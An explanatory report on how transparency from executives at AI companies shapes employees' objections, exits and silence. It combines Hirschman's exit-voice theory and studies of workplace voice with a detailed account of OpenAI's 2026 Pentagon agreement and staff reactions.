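# Transparency and employee voice in AI companies: how executive decisions shape internal dissent

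## Who objects, to what, and by what means

Employees use voice when they try to change an organisation's decision while staying in it. Exit means leaving, whether quietly or in public protest, and silence means having a concern but not raising it. Staff at AI companies have repeatedly used voice and exit since 2018, most often over military contracts and over how fast their employers build more capable systems. Transparency matters because employees can only object to what they know about. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who said that many colleagues did not know about a new Pentagon contract because Google had never clearly told them of it.

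Most of the disputes discussed here involve five American companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to the investor site InterCapital, seven former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, citing differences over OpenAI's direction on safety. Google builds the Gemini models at DeepMind. Like Google, Microsoft and Meta are large, older businesses in which AI is one of several activities.

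### Why AI researchers have bargaining power

Many developers of the most capable AI models began as research laboratories. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes scientific cultures that prized openness and collaboration, and employers that still let researchers argue about the industry on X. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They similarly recall a workplace where staff could disagree openly and drew on outside safety organisations. They have an obvious interest in describing it that way, but OpenAI's staff policy also commits the company to protecting good-faith disagreement and debate.

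The companies also depend on very scarce specialists. Curi reports that competition to hire in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. When a specialist leaves, quite possibly for a direct rival, the employer may be unable to replace their skills.

Much of this pay is equity, meaning shares or share-like rights in the company. An employee typically receives a grant on joining and earns it in portions over time, which is called vesting. An employee who leaves normally keeps the vested portion, and the rest lapses. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios (2026), in *Scoop*, that staff there had to stay six months before any stock vested. He left after four months with no Anthropic stock, though he still held equity from his earlier job at OpenAI.

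Equity can make it easier or harder for an employee to object. Someone with a large vested stake can afford to quit, while a recent hire gives up a lot of money by leaving. Shareholding employees also gain when the valuation rises, so they have a reason to keep quiet about concerns that might slow the company down. Anthropic's management appears to worry about this. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that the company, while preparing a stock market listing that could enrich more than 2,500 employees, was reportedly asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero.

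However, owning shares does not give staff control. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes a special class of employee stock that carries votes only on limited matters. A company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, and a separate trust will choose the majority of the board. Employees who want to change a decision therefore have to persuade the people who made it or put pressure on them.

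How much influence researchers have is harder to establish. Curi notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, and that the company came to support AI bills in Illinois and California. Researchers and other employees credit their own pressure for OpenAI's shift on regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed its positions to what the company was seeing in its technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. All of these may have contributed, and the public record does not show how much each one mattered.

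Not all employees have this leverage. Current and former Google employees have said that theirs has eroded since 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over a military project around that time, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting, and said the company had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff used for organising. Bargaining power seems to belong mainly to a small group of researchers whom rivals would hire immediately. Policy advisers and ordinary software engineers have much less of it.

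### What staff object to

A contested project is a contract, product or line of research that a visible group of a company's staff opposes. These projects fall roughly into four kinds.

- Military and surveillance contracts, where staff object above all to mass surveillance of citizens and to weapons that select and attack targets without human oversight.
- Safety and the speed of development, where staff fear that companies are building or releasing models faster than anyone can understand or control them.
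- Risky consumer products, such as the "adult mode" for ChatGPT that an OpenAI vice president opposed before her dismissal, which Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot's "adult mode" reportedly fired*, describes.
- The use of staff data, as at Meta, which in April 2026 was installing software on US employees' computers to record clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training, according to Roytburg (2026).

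Employees in the Meta dispute were defending their own privacy at work, the traditional ground of labour organising. In the other three kinds of dispute, the people staff believe to be at risk are mostly outside the company.

### The means of objection

The means below are listed roughly in order of how much an employee stands to lose by using them, from least to most. Disputes do not always follow this order, and some people resign without trying any of the earlier steps.

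At an all-hands meeting, the whole staff gathers, usually to hear executives explain plans and take questions. An employee who objects there does so in front of executives and colleagues, who all know who raised the objection. The formal risk is small because companies invite the questions, but the employee can lose goodwill, which is difficult to prove. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation for raising a concern, even in subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. That exclusion is reasonable, because a manager must be able to criticise the work of a person who has complained, but it leaves room to dispute whether any poor review that follows is retaliation.

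A reporting channel is a formal route inside a company for raising misconduct or safety concerns with a few people. At OpenAI, the compliance team receives reports, and employees can use a line that allows anonymous two-way messaging. Reporters risk being identified and punished. AIWI, an organisation that advises AI company insiders, warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights, because standard American employment terms leave management free to dismiss employees. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally made up over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This share does not measure the risk of reporting internally, because if most people report internally first, they will make up most of the cases even when each report carries only a modest risk.

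In an internal petition, employees send a signed demand to their own management. The Decoder (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, in February 2026 to ask for limits on military use of Gemini. Signers reveal themselves to people with power over their pay and promotion, and rely on their numbers for safety. They may also have some legal protection. *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (News Times, 2026) noted that Meta's petitioners invoked the National Labor Relations Act, the US law on collective action by workers. The act protects organising over working conditions, so it suits a complaint about keystroke tracking better than one about a Pentagon contract.

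A joint letter is a public letter from staff of several companies to their leaders or to government. One such letter, "We will not be divided", urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse Pentagon demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It started in February 2026 with nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google (The Decoder), and had nearly 900 by March (Fortune, 2026).

Signing a joint letter does not always mean defying an employer. In July 2026, staff of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios, 2026,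 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A first-day copy of the list shows 267 anonymous signers out of 1,134 (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It is not known why nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names from a public statement that several of their bosses supported.

Whistleblowing is disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. It overlaps with the reporting channel, since an employee who tells the compliance team about fraud is already a whistleblower. Outside the company, an employee may go to a regulator, a member of Congress or, in California, the attorney general, who runs a hotline. The employee risks dismissal, a legal fight over confidential information and a damaged reputation with future employers. OpenAI tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without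 notifying the company first, but it lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct. According to its policy, the law in the European Union may protect disclosure to the public, but only in limited circumstances, for instance after an internal or official report has brought no appropriate action in time.

Resignation is the only one of these steps that always involves a loss for the employee, who gives up a salary, any unvested equity and a say in later decisions. If the employee leaves quietly, the manager and a few colleagues may be the only ones who learn why. A public resignation can reach a very large audience. Axios reported that Coxon's announcement drew over 115 million views within days. A public resignation can also encourage people who stay. Fortune (2026) reported in September that two current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work,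 had publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had written.

### Disagreement, wrongdoing and danger

An employee may believe a decision is badly wrong even if it is lawful and carefully considered. Company channels and whistleblower laws offer little help then, because they were designed for other cases.

OpenAI's policy distinguishes disagreement from misconduct. The company asks employees who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." The policy defines misconduct as breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. OpenAI investigates credible allegations of misconduct, aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and ordinarily gives an update within 30 days.

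At OpenAI, an AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, third parties or society. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may take the concern to senior leadership or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already handling it as a business or policy decision. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. Management has a case for this arrangement, since experts disagree about AI risk and somebody has to decide. But if an employee thinks the decision-makers themselves are mistaken, the concern may go back to those same people.

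California law makes a comparable distinction, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the state. LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the state's general statute protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53, an AI transparency act adopted in September 2025, also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken a law. This added protection applies only to covered employees, which in SB 53 means staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain listed types.

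Before SB 53, current and former employees of AI companies had complained about this gap in the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. They wrote that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated, as quoted in The Hill. SB 53 closes part of the gap for safety staff. It does little for opponents of military work, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. A Google engineer who considers a lawful Pentagon contract immoral can sign a petition or resign, but neither statute would protect a report about it.

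Whether a worry is a disagreement or a suspected violation depends on the facts behind it. An employee who believes that a large developer is releasing models too quickly is disagreeing with a business decision. If the same employee has reason to believe that the company skipped a test its published safety framework requires, that is a suspected violation of SB 53, which any employee may report to the authorities. How an employee objects also matters. OpenAI treats mishandling restricted data as misconduct, and it cited the mishandling of sensitive information as its reason for the three dismissals in October 2026. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the dismissed researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety.

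### Main episodes, 2018 to 2026

- 2018: Google employees protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decides not to renew the contract.
- February 2019: Microsoft employees call on the company to cancel a US Army contract for augmented-reality headsets.
- 2021: Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic.
- April 2024: Google dismisses employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.
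- June 2024: Current and former AI company employees publish the "Right to Warn" letter.
- February 2025: Google removes from its AI principles the pledge not to develop AI for weapons.
- August 2025: Microsoft dismisses employees who had protested against the Israeli military's use of its cloud services.
- January 2026: OpenAI dismisses Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who had opposed "adult mode", after a colleague accuses her of sex discrimination, which she denies.
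- February 2026: Google and OpenAI employees publish "We will not be divided".
- March 2026: News breaks that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, has left over the Pentagon controversy.
- April 2026: Close to 600 Google employees sign a letter against the company's new Pentagon contract.
- May 2026: Meta employees distribute flyers and a petition against the tracking software on their computers.
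- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, executives among them, sign "Pacing the Frontier".
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic in public protest.
- October 2026: OpenAI dismisses Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

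## How speaking up and leaving are connected

Employees who dislike a decision can leave or try to change it, and how easily they can do one affects how well the other works. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard account of this relationship in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He wrote mainly about customers, party members and citizens, but later researchers have often applied his terms to employees.

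### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman starts from an organisation whose performance is getting worse, and asks what might lead its managers to notice and correct this. When customers or members exit, managers learn from falling sales or membership that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. Voice carries more information, because people who complain usually say what they object to. It also takes more effort, and it works only if someone with authority listens.

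When leaving is easy, an organisation can lose the people most likely to speak up. Hirschman came to this idea in Nigeria, where the state railway performed badly even though it competed with lorries for freight, which an economist would normally expect to improve the service. The customers who might have complained loudest sent their goods by road, and the railway's managers could tolerate the lost revenue because public money covered it. Hirschman made a similar argument about state schools. The parents who care most about quality, and who would have pressed hardest for improvement, are often the first to move their children to private schools. At an AI company, the staff most troubled by a project may likewise be the first to go. Management would then hear fewer objections without having changed anything. The company's retention rate, the share of staff still employed after a stated period,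 would not show this, because it does not distinguish critics from other staff.

However, voice is also weak when people cannot leave, since managers can safely ignore their criticism. Hirschman thought voice worked best when members could leave, and managers knew it, but did not leave at the first disappointment. For the threat of leaving to be credible, the employee must be able to carry it out, and the departure must be one that would hurt the company.

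The political scientist Scott Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* later treated this as a bargaining problem. In the model, leaders can prevent damaging departures by choosing a different policy. Voice also takes effort to organise, but it gives members a share of what everyone gains by avoiding those departures. If losing a team would hurt a company more than changing a contract, both sides can gain from a deal.

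Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment to the organisation that makes a member slower to leave. It gives members a reason to speak up and keeps them there long enough for speaking up to have an effect. A loyal employee can therefore be a persistent critic, and a threat to resign may impress managers more when it comes from someone who clearly wants to stay. Loyalty can also keep people in an organisation too long. Hirschman recognised that some loyal members say nothing and trust that things will improve.

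Hirschman saw a special difficulty with leaving when an organisation's output affects everyone, including those who leave. A customer who changes brands escapes the bad product, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. The official may reasonably stay if leaving would make the policy worse, and this reason can seem stronger the more dangerous the policy is. Hirschman had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. He drew on the former official James Thomson's account of how the Johnson administration gave its doubters a recognised role as in-house dissenters, whose objections colleagues came to expect and could easily discount.

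Hirschman's theory has been influential but not easy to test. Dowding and colleagues (2000) reviewed three decades of work on it in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* and called the results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was. They thought researchers needed to separate different kinds of exit and voice before they could derive testable predictions. The AI disputes illustrate the problem. A researcher who moves quietly to a competitor and one who resigns in public have both exited, but management and colleagues learn very different things from them.

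### The choice as an inequality

A simple inequality brings most of these considerations together. An employee stays if:

W + pV − M > O

W is the pay and equity the employee expects from staying. If objecting has probability p of working and success is worth V to the employee, the expected value of objecting is pV. M is the amount of money that would make up for the moral burden of working at a company that runs the project. O is the value of the best outside offer.

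Suppose an engineer values these, in thousands of dollars a year, at W = 500, V = 200, M = 100 and O = 430, and thinks an objection has a one-in-five chance of succeeding. Staying is then worth 440, slightly more than the outside offer. These numbers are invented, and each row below changes only one of them.

| What changes | Value of staying | Outside offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 + 40 − 100 = 440 | 430 | Stays |
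| Management shows that the project is narrower than the engineer feared (M falls to 60) | 500 + 40 − 60 = 480 | 430 | Stays |
| Management reveals that the project goes further than the engineer knew (M rises to 150) | 500 + 40 − 150 = 390 | 430 | Leaves |
| Management shows that the decision is still open (p rises to 0.5) | 500 + 100 − 100 = 500 | 430 | Stays |
| Management announces that the decision is final (p falls to 0) | 500 + 0 − 100 = 400 | 430 | Leaves |
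| The engineer learns that a rival would take over the contract anyway (V falls to 100) | 500 + 20 − 100 = 420 | 430 | Leaves |
| The company's shares lose value (W falls to 470) | 470 + 40 − 100 = 410 | 430 | Leaves |
| A competitor raises its offer (O rises to 460) | 440 | 460 | Leaves |

Better information from management leads an employee to stay when the truth is milder than they had believed, or when it shows that objecting might still work. For example, the same engineer might be about to resign after hearing a rumour that M is 150. An accurate account that returns the engineer's estimate of M to 100 raises the value of staying from 390 to 440, so the engineer stays. Better information leads employees to leave when the truth is worse than they thought or the decision is more settled.

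A single disclosure can persuade some employees to stay and others to leave. If a company publishes a military contract that rules out autonomous weapons but allows intelligence analysis, an engineer who feared the weapons may stay, while a colleague who thought the contract covered only office software may leave. The effect of transparency on staff turnover therefore depends on what people believed beforehand. Management has the least incentive to be open when the facts are worse than the rumours, although staying quiet may only postpone the departures until someone leaks the facts. Announcing plainly that a decision is final also has benefits, even if some people resign. It ends an argument that takes up everyone's time, and it spares employees from staying in the false hope of changing the outcome.

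Hirschman's argument applies here because the inputs also affect one another. A better outside offer makes leaving more attractive, but it can also make management take an objection more seriously. If O rises to 450 and p doubles to 0.4 as a result, staying is worth 480 and the engineer stays. Departures can weaken the objections of those who remain. If several critics resign and p falls from 0.2 to 0.1 because so few people are left to sign a petition, staying is worth only 420 and the engineer leaves too, even though the project hasn't changed.

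The inequality does not describe some people well. An employee who thinks building certain weapons is simply wrong will not do it for any amount of money, so M has no meaningful dollar value for that person. Hardly anyone knows p, so employees have to guess it, largely from how managers treated the last person who objected.

### Why employees stay silent

The example has so far assumed that employees lose nothing by objecting. In practice, they may lose goodwill, a promotion or the job, and someone who stays will speak up only if pV is greater than the expected loss. For the engineer above, pV is 40. If they expect to lose the equivalent of 60 by objecting, they will say nothing. Staying is then worth only 400, because they no longer count on any benefit from objecting, so they take the outside offer. Fear of speaking up can therefore lead to resignations that management did not expect.

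Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, media and other industries about times they had kept a concern from their bosses. Thirty-four (85%) had done so at least once over something they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The concerns they withheld included disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%) and ethical or fairness issues (20%).

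The most common reason people gave for staying silent was fear of being labeled a "troublemaker" or "complainer" (30%). Others feared damaging relationships they relied on (27.5%), thought that speaking up would make no difference (25%), or feared punishment such as losing their job or a promotion (22.5%). In the inequality, a sense of futility corresponds to a low p, while the other reasons are harms people expect from speaking up. An anti-retaliation policy deals most directly with punishment but can do little about colleagues who come to see someone as difficult.

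The researchers recruited a small sample from part-time MBA classes, offering a gift-certificate raffle as an incentive, and asked specifically about occasions when people had felt unable to speak. The 85% figure therefore shows that silence is a common experience, but not how often employees keep quiet when they have something to say.

Twenty-six of the 34 thought their colleagues were holding back about the same problem. *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of a theory Morrison and Milliken published in 2000, explains how this can happen across a whole organisation. They argue that managers often fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and assume that staff are self-interested and that management knows best. Such managers ask for few opinions and react badly to the ones they get. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless. Senior management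 may then mistake their silence for agreement.

Employees can wrongly conclude that a colleague was punished for speaking up. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may assume that the dissent was the cause, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. This can create a chilling effect, in which remaining staff stay silent because of what they saw happen to a colleague. An AI company that dismisses a known critic for a good, unrelated reason may face the same problem, particularly if privacy prevents it from explaining the dismissal. Morrison and Milliken proposed their theory without testing it, so the link from silence to stress and turnover is only a hypothesis.

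### Whether managers who listen keep their staff

Some of the best quantitative evidence on managers and voice comes from restaurants. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts in one chain about their general manager's behaviour and their own willingness to speak up. They then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Employees who saw their manager as open to ideas reported speaking up more. In the second study, this held after the researchers controlled for how much people had spoken up earlier. Psychological safety, the belief that taking a risk such as speaking up will not lead to personal harm, seemed to explain the link.

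Leadership had a modest effect, explaining an additional 6% of the variation in voice in the first study and 2% in the second. The first study also relied entirely on self-reports, so contented employees might have rated both their managers and their own candour highly. Detert and Burris distinguished between announcing an open-door policy and welcoming what people come in to say. Staff may likewise judge an executive's invitation to disagree by what happens after someone accepts it.

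Detert and Trevino (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, interviewed 89 people at a high-tech multinational and found that leaders above the immediate supervisor also influenced whether employees thought it safe or worthwhile to speak up. Contested projects at AI companies usually come from those higher levels, so a sympathetic team leader may not be enough to persuade employees to raise objections.

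*When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013), a study of 136 restaurants, bears most directly on whether voice prevents exit. It used data from two points in time and looked at three signs that managers could and would change things: their openness to change, their participation in decisions, and their access to resources. More employee voice went with lower turnover where these were high, but with higher turnover where they were low. Inviting objections that nobody has the power to act on may do more harm than good. The finding is a correlation, though, and a badly run restaurant could easily produce both complaints and resignations.

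Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008) found in *Quitting before leaving* that, among 499 restaurant managers, those who intended to quit tended to speak up less. This complicates Hirschman's view of the threat to leave. An employee with a good alternative may use it as leverage, or may stop caring enough to argue. If the second response is common, management hears least from employees who are about to leave.

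In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), Richard Freeman and James Medoff compared union and non-union workers in several large American surveys and found that union members quit less often, even at similar pay. They argued that bargaining and grievance procedures give workers a collective voice, which lets them fix problems they would otherwise have left to escape. But unionised jobs also tend to reward long service through pensions and seniority rules, and may attract people who already want to stay. A petition by AI researchers is also a form of collective voice, but management usually has no duty to negotiate over it.

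### Internal reports, lawsuits and fraud

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 listed American firms. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, firms faced fewer lawsuits when more employees used these systems, gave more information and saw management follow up. In their own summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch say that more reports can reflect management's effort to deal with problems early and do not necessarily mean that a firm has more problems.

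Managers therefore have a selfish reason to welcome reports. IZA World of Labor lists avoiding fines and limiting bad publicity among the benefits of reporting wrongdoing internally. The figures on lawsuits do not prove that reports prevented any, because good management might lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The figures also concern matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, whereas a dispute over a lawful model release may give nobody grounds to sue.

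Fraud research also shows why insiders matter in exposing wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection did not rest mainly on investors, auditors and the securities regulator, and that employees, journalists and industry regulators played an important part. Employees had access to information that outsiders lacked, and financial rewards helped to explain why some came forward. The study could include only frauds that were eventually detected, so it cannot show how many employees knew of others and kept quiet.

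Staff at AI companies have a similar advantage in information, since they may see test results or contract terms that outsiders can't. But their information is often harder to act on than evidence of accounting fraud, because a court can establish that accounts were false, while experts may disagree for years about whether a future model will be dangerous.

### Software engineers and AI researchers

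Research on software engineers is closer to the AI disputes. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. Respondents raised military uses most often (17), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The researchers recruited participants through social media, programming sites and a developer meetup. Participants chose to take part because they had such concerns, so the counts do not measure how common the concerns are among engineers in general.

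The interviews are more useful for seeing when objections succeed. One engineer reported a possible error in construction crane simulations, and the company investigated and fixed it. Another worked for a payday lender and objected to the business itself. He saw no point in raising this with the founders, because that would have meant asking them to close the company. Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve the more they called an organisation's established goals into question. By that measure, an AI company is more likely to agree to add a safety test than to slow the development of its main product.

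Threats to quit had mixed results. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update, and management reconsidered. Another participant thought a group threat worked better because a company might not manage without so many people. Resignations also varied in effect. One respondent's employer hired someone else, while a client cancelled a project after the contractor working on it quit. The outcome seems to have depended largely on how easily people could be replaced, as Hirschman's theory would suggest.

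Savings, family support or an inheritance also made it easier to refuse work, while dependants and debts made it harder. Engineers on employer-sponsored visas who lost their jobs might have to find another quickly or leave the country, so even a well-paid foreign researcher may have poor alternatives to staying. Some participants said trust and access to executives helped them raise concerns, but others found it harder to object to a friendly boss. A few stayed and deliberately did poor work. This fits none of Hirschman's categories well, and an employer could reasonably consider it worse than open refusal.

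Many engineers with doubts may simply do what their employer asks. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers by the research firm RIWI. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Nearly three quarters said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". That wording covers a wide range of systems, some of them defensible, and answers to a hypothetical question may not match what people do at work.

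It is hard to say whether the restaurant results would be stronger or weaker among highly paid AI researchers. Detert and Burris suspected that their estimates were low, because restaurant staff can take their skills to another employer nearby. They expected a manager's openness to matter more where employees are tied to one firm. Leading AI researchers can also move easily, but unvested equity may tie them to their employer more firmly than restaurant workers are tied to theirs.

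The nature of their concern is probably a larger difference. A server who leaves a bad restaurant no longer has to work there, and an employee who leaves a fraudulent company at least stops taking part in the fraud. A researcher who believes AI development endangers the public remains exposed to that danger after resigning, like Hirschman's official after leaving the government. The researcher may stay to influence the work, fearing that a less cautious person would take the job. That judgement will sometimes be right, but it is also convenient for somebody with a lot of unvested equity, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell the two cases apart.

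## How executives decide and announce contested projects

An objection has a better chance when employees can raise it before the company has committed itself, and when they know exactly what they are objecting to. Both depend largely on how open executives are with staff. That openness has four parts:

- Timing: whether staff hear about a project before or after the company signs.
- Detail: whether they see the contract, selected clauses or only a summary.
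- Consistency: whether the project matches what executives said earlier.
- Openness to change: whether management can and will still alter the decision.

A company can do well on one part and badly on another. For example, staff who hear early about a decision that executives will not reconsider have more time to look for another job, but they cannot influence the decision. If staff see only a summary, they may be unable to judge consistency, because the important exceptions are usually in the contract.

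OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February and March 2026 is unusually well documented. Most accounts of the internal meetings come from anonymous attendees, but several news organisations reported the main remarks.

### The dispute behind the agreement

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototype AI tools. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain the records he used, which run to more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The official announcements in 2025 contained few details, so employees who relied on them would have learned little about what their companies had agreed to build.

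The Pentagon then pressed the companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", including on classified networks. Anthropic's Claude already ran on those networks, but the company insisted that the military not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The disagreement became public in mid-February, when Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) described months of difficult talks.

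The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop the limits. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might declare it a "supply-chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries. The label would effectively stop any firm that does business with the military from using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*).

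### OpenAI from 26 February to 3 March

On the evening of 26 February, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI, like Anthropic, opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and wanted humans to stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He called these the company's main red lines.

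In the same memo, Altman told staff that he hoped to reach his own deal for classified work. He said the contract would permit everything except illegal uses and those that did not suit a cloud system, and he gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of what it would exclude. He said he would meet the safety teams the next day before deciding, and promised an all-hands meeting and office hours.

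On Friday, before the deadline, Altman said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*). President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just after that order, Altman told an all-hands meeting that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging.

*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes the meeting, drawing on an attendee and a summary. Staff heard that OpenAI would run its own "safety stack", meaning the technical, policy and human controls around a model, and that the government would not force the company to override a model's refusal. The models would run only in the cloud and not on "edge systems", which can include drones. Altman also said the government was willing to name OpenAI's red lines in the contract. Leaders told staff that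 foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for them. A few hours later, Altman announced the agreement on X.

Staff therefore heard about the deal before the company announced it. Altman's Thursday memo had told employees that he was negotiating for OpenAI while backing Anthropic, though Gold wrote in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that "it turned out" he had been doing so. Employees had about a day's notice that Altman wanted a deal and only a few hours' notice that one was close. That was enough time to ask a question at a meeting, but hardly enough to study a contract or organise a response.

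OpenAI published parts of the contract on Saturday, and Altman answered questions about it on X. He admitted that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). By Monday 2 March, he had written in an internal memo, which he also shared on social media, that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out on Friday. He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the conflict, "but I think it just looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

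At the same time, Altman announced new contract terms that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

Altman held another all-hands meeting on Tuesday 3 March. It was his first chance to take employees' questions since the deal, according to *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'*, an ABC report carried by The Pulse of NH, quotes a source who said Altman told employees they might think the recent strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela was bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

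Altman was talking about military operations, though out of context the remark sounds like a refusal to listen to staff at all. By "you" he may well have meant the company as much as the people in the room. Bloomberg's source said Altman was describing the Pentagon's position, that it wanted OpenAI's expertise on the technology but not its opinion of particular military actions. Gold reported that Altman called rushing the deal out a "mistake" at the same meeting.

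OpenAI had also just changed the contract, so parts of the decision were still open after the announcement. It is unclear how much staff influenced the change. Customers, outside lawyers and activists were complaining at the same time, and OpenAI said publicly that it wrote the new wording to make its principles as clear as possible. The company did not reconsider the deal itself or the permission for "all lawful purposes".

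### What staff could check

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from the contract, which readers can compare with what Altman had told staff on Thursday.

| Subject | Altman's memo to staff | Contract wording OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any use except those that are unlawful or unsuited to the cloud | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols |
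| Autonomous weapons | AI should not be used for autonomous lethal weapons | The system will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | AI should not be used for mass surveillance | Saturday: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Monday: no intentional domestic surveillance |
| High-stakes decisions | Humans should remain involved | The system will not take over decisions for which the same rules require human approval |

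The contract matches the detailed proposal in the memo fairly well, but is less consistent with the simple claim that OpenAI and Anthropic shared the same limits. Anthropic wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that did not depend on government policy, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only where existing rules require human control.

OpenAI argued that its other safeguards made up the difference. It reasoned that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself, and the contract allowed only cloud deployment. OpenAI would also control the safety stack and involve engineers and researchers with security clearances. On this basis, it said its guarantees were better than those in Anthropic's original contract.

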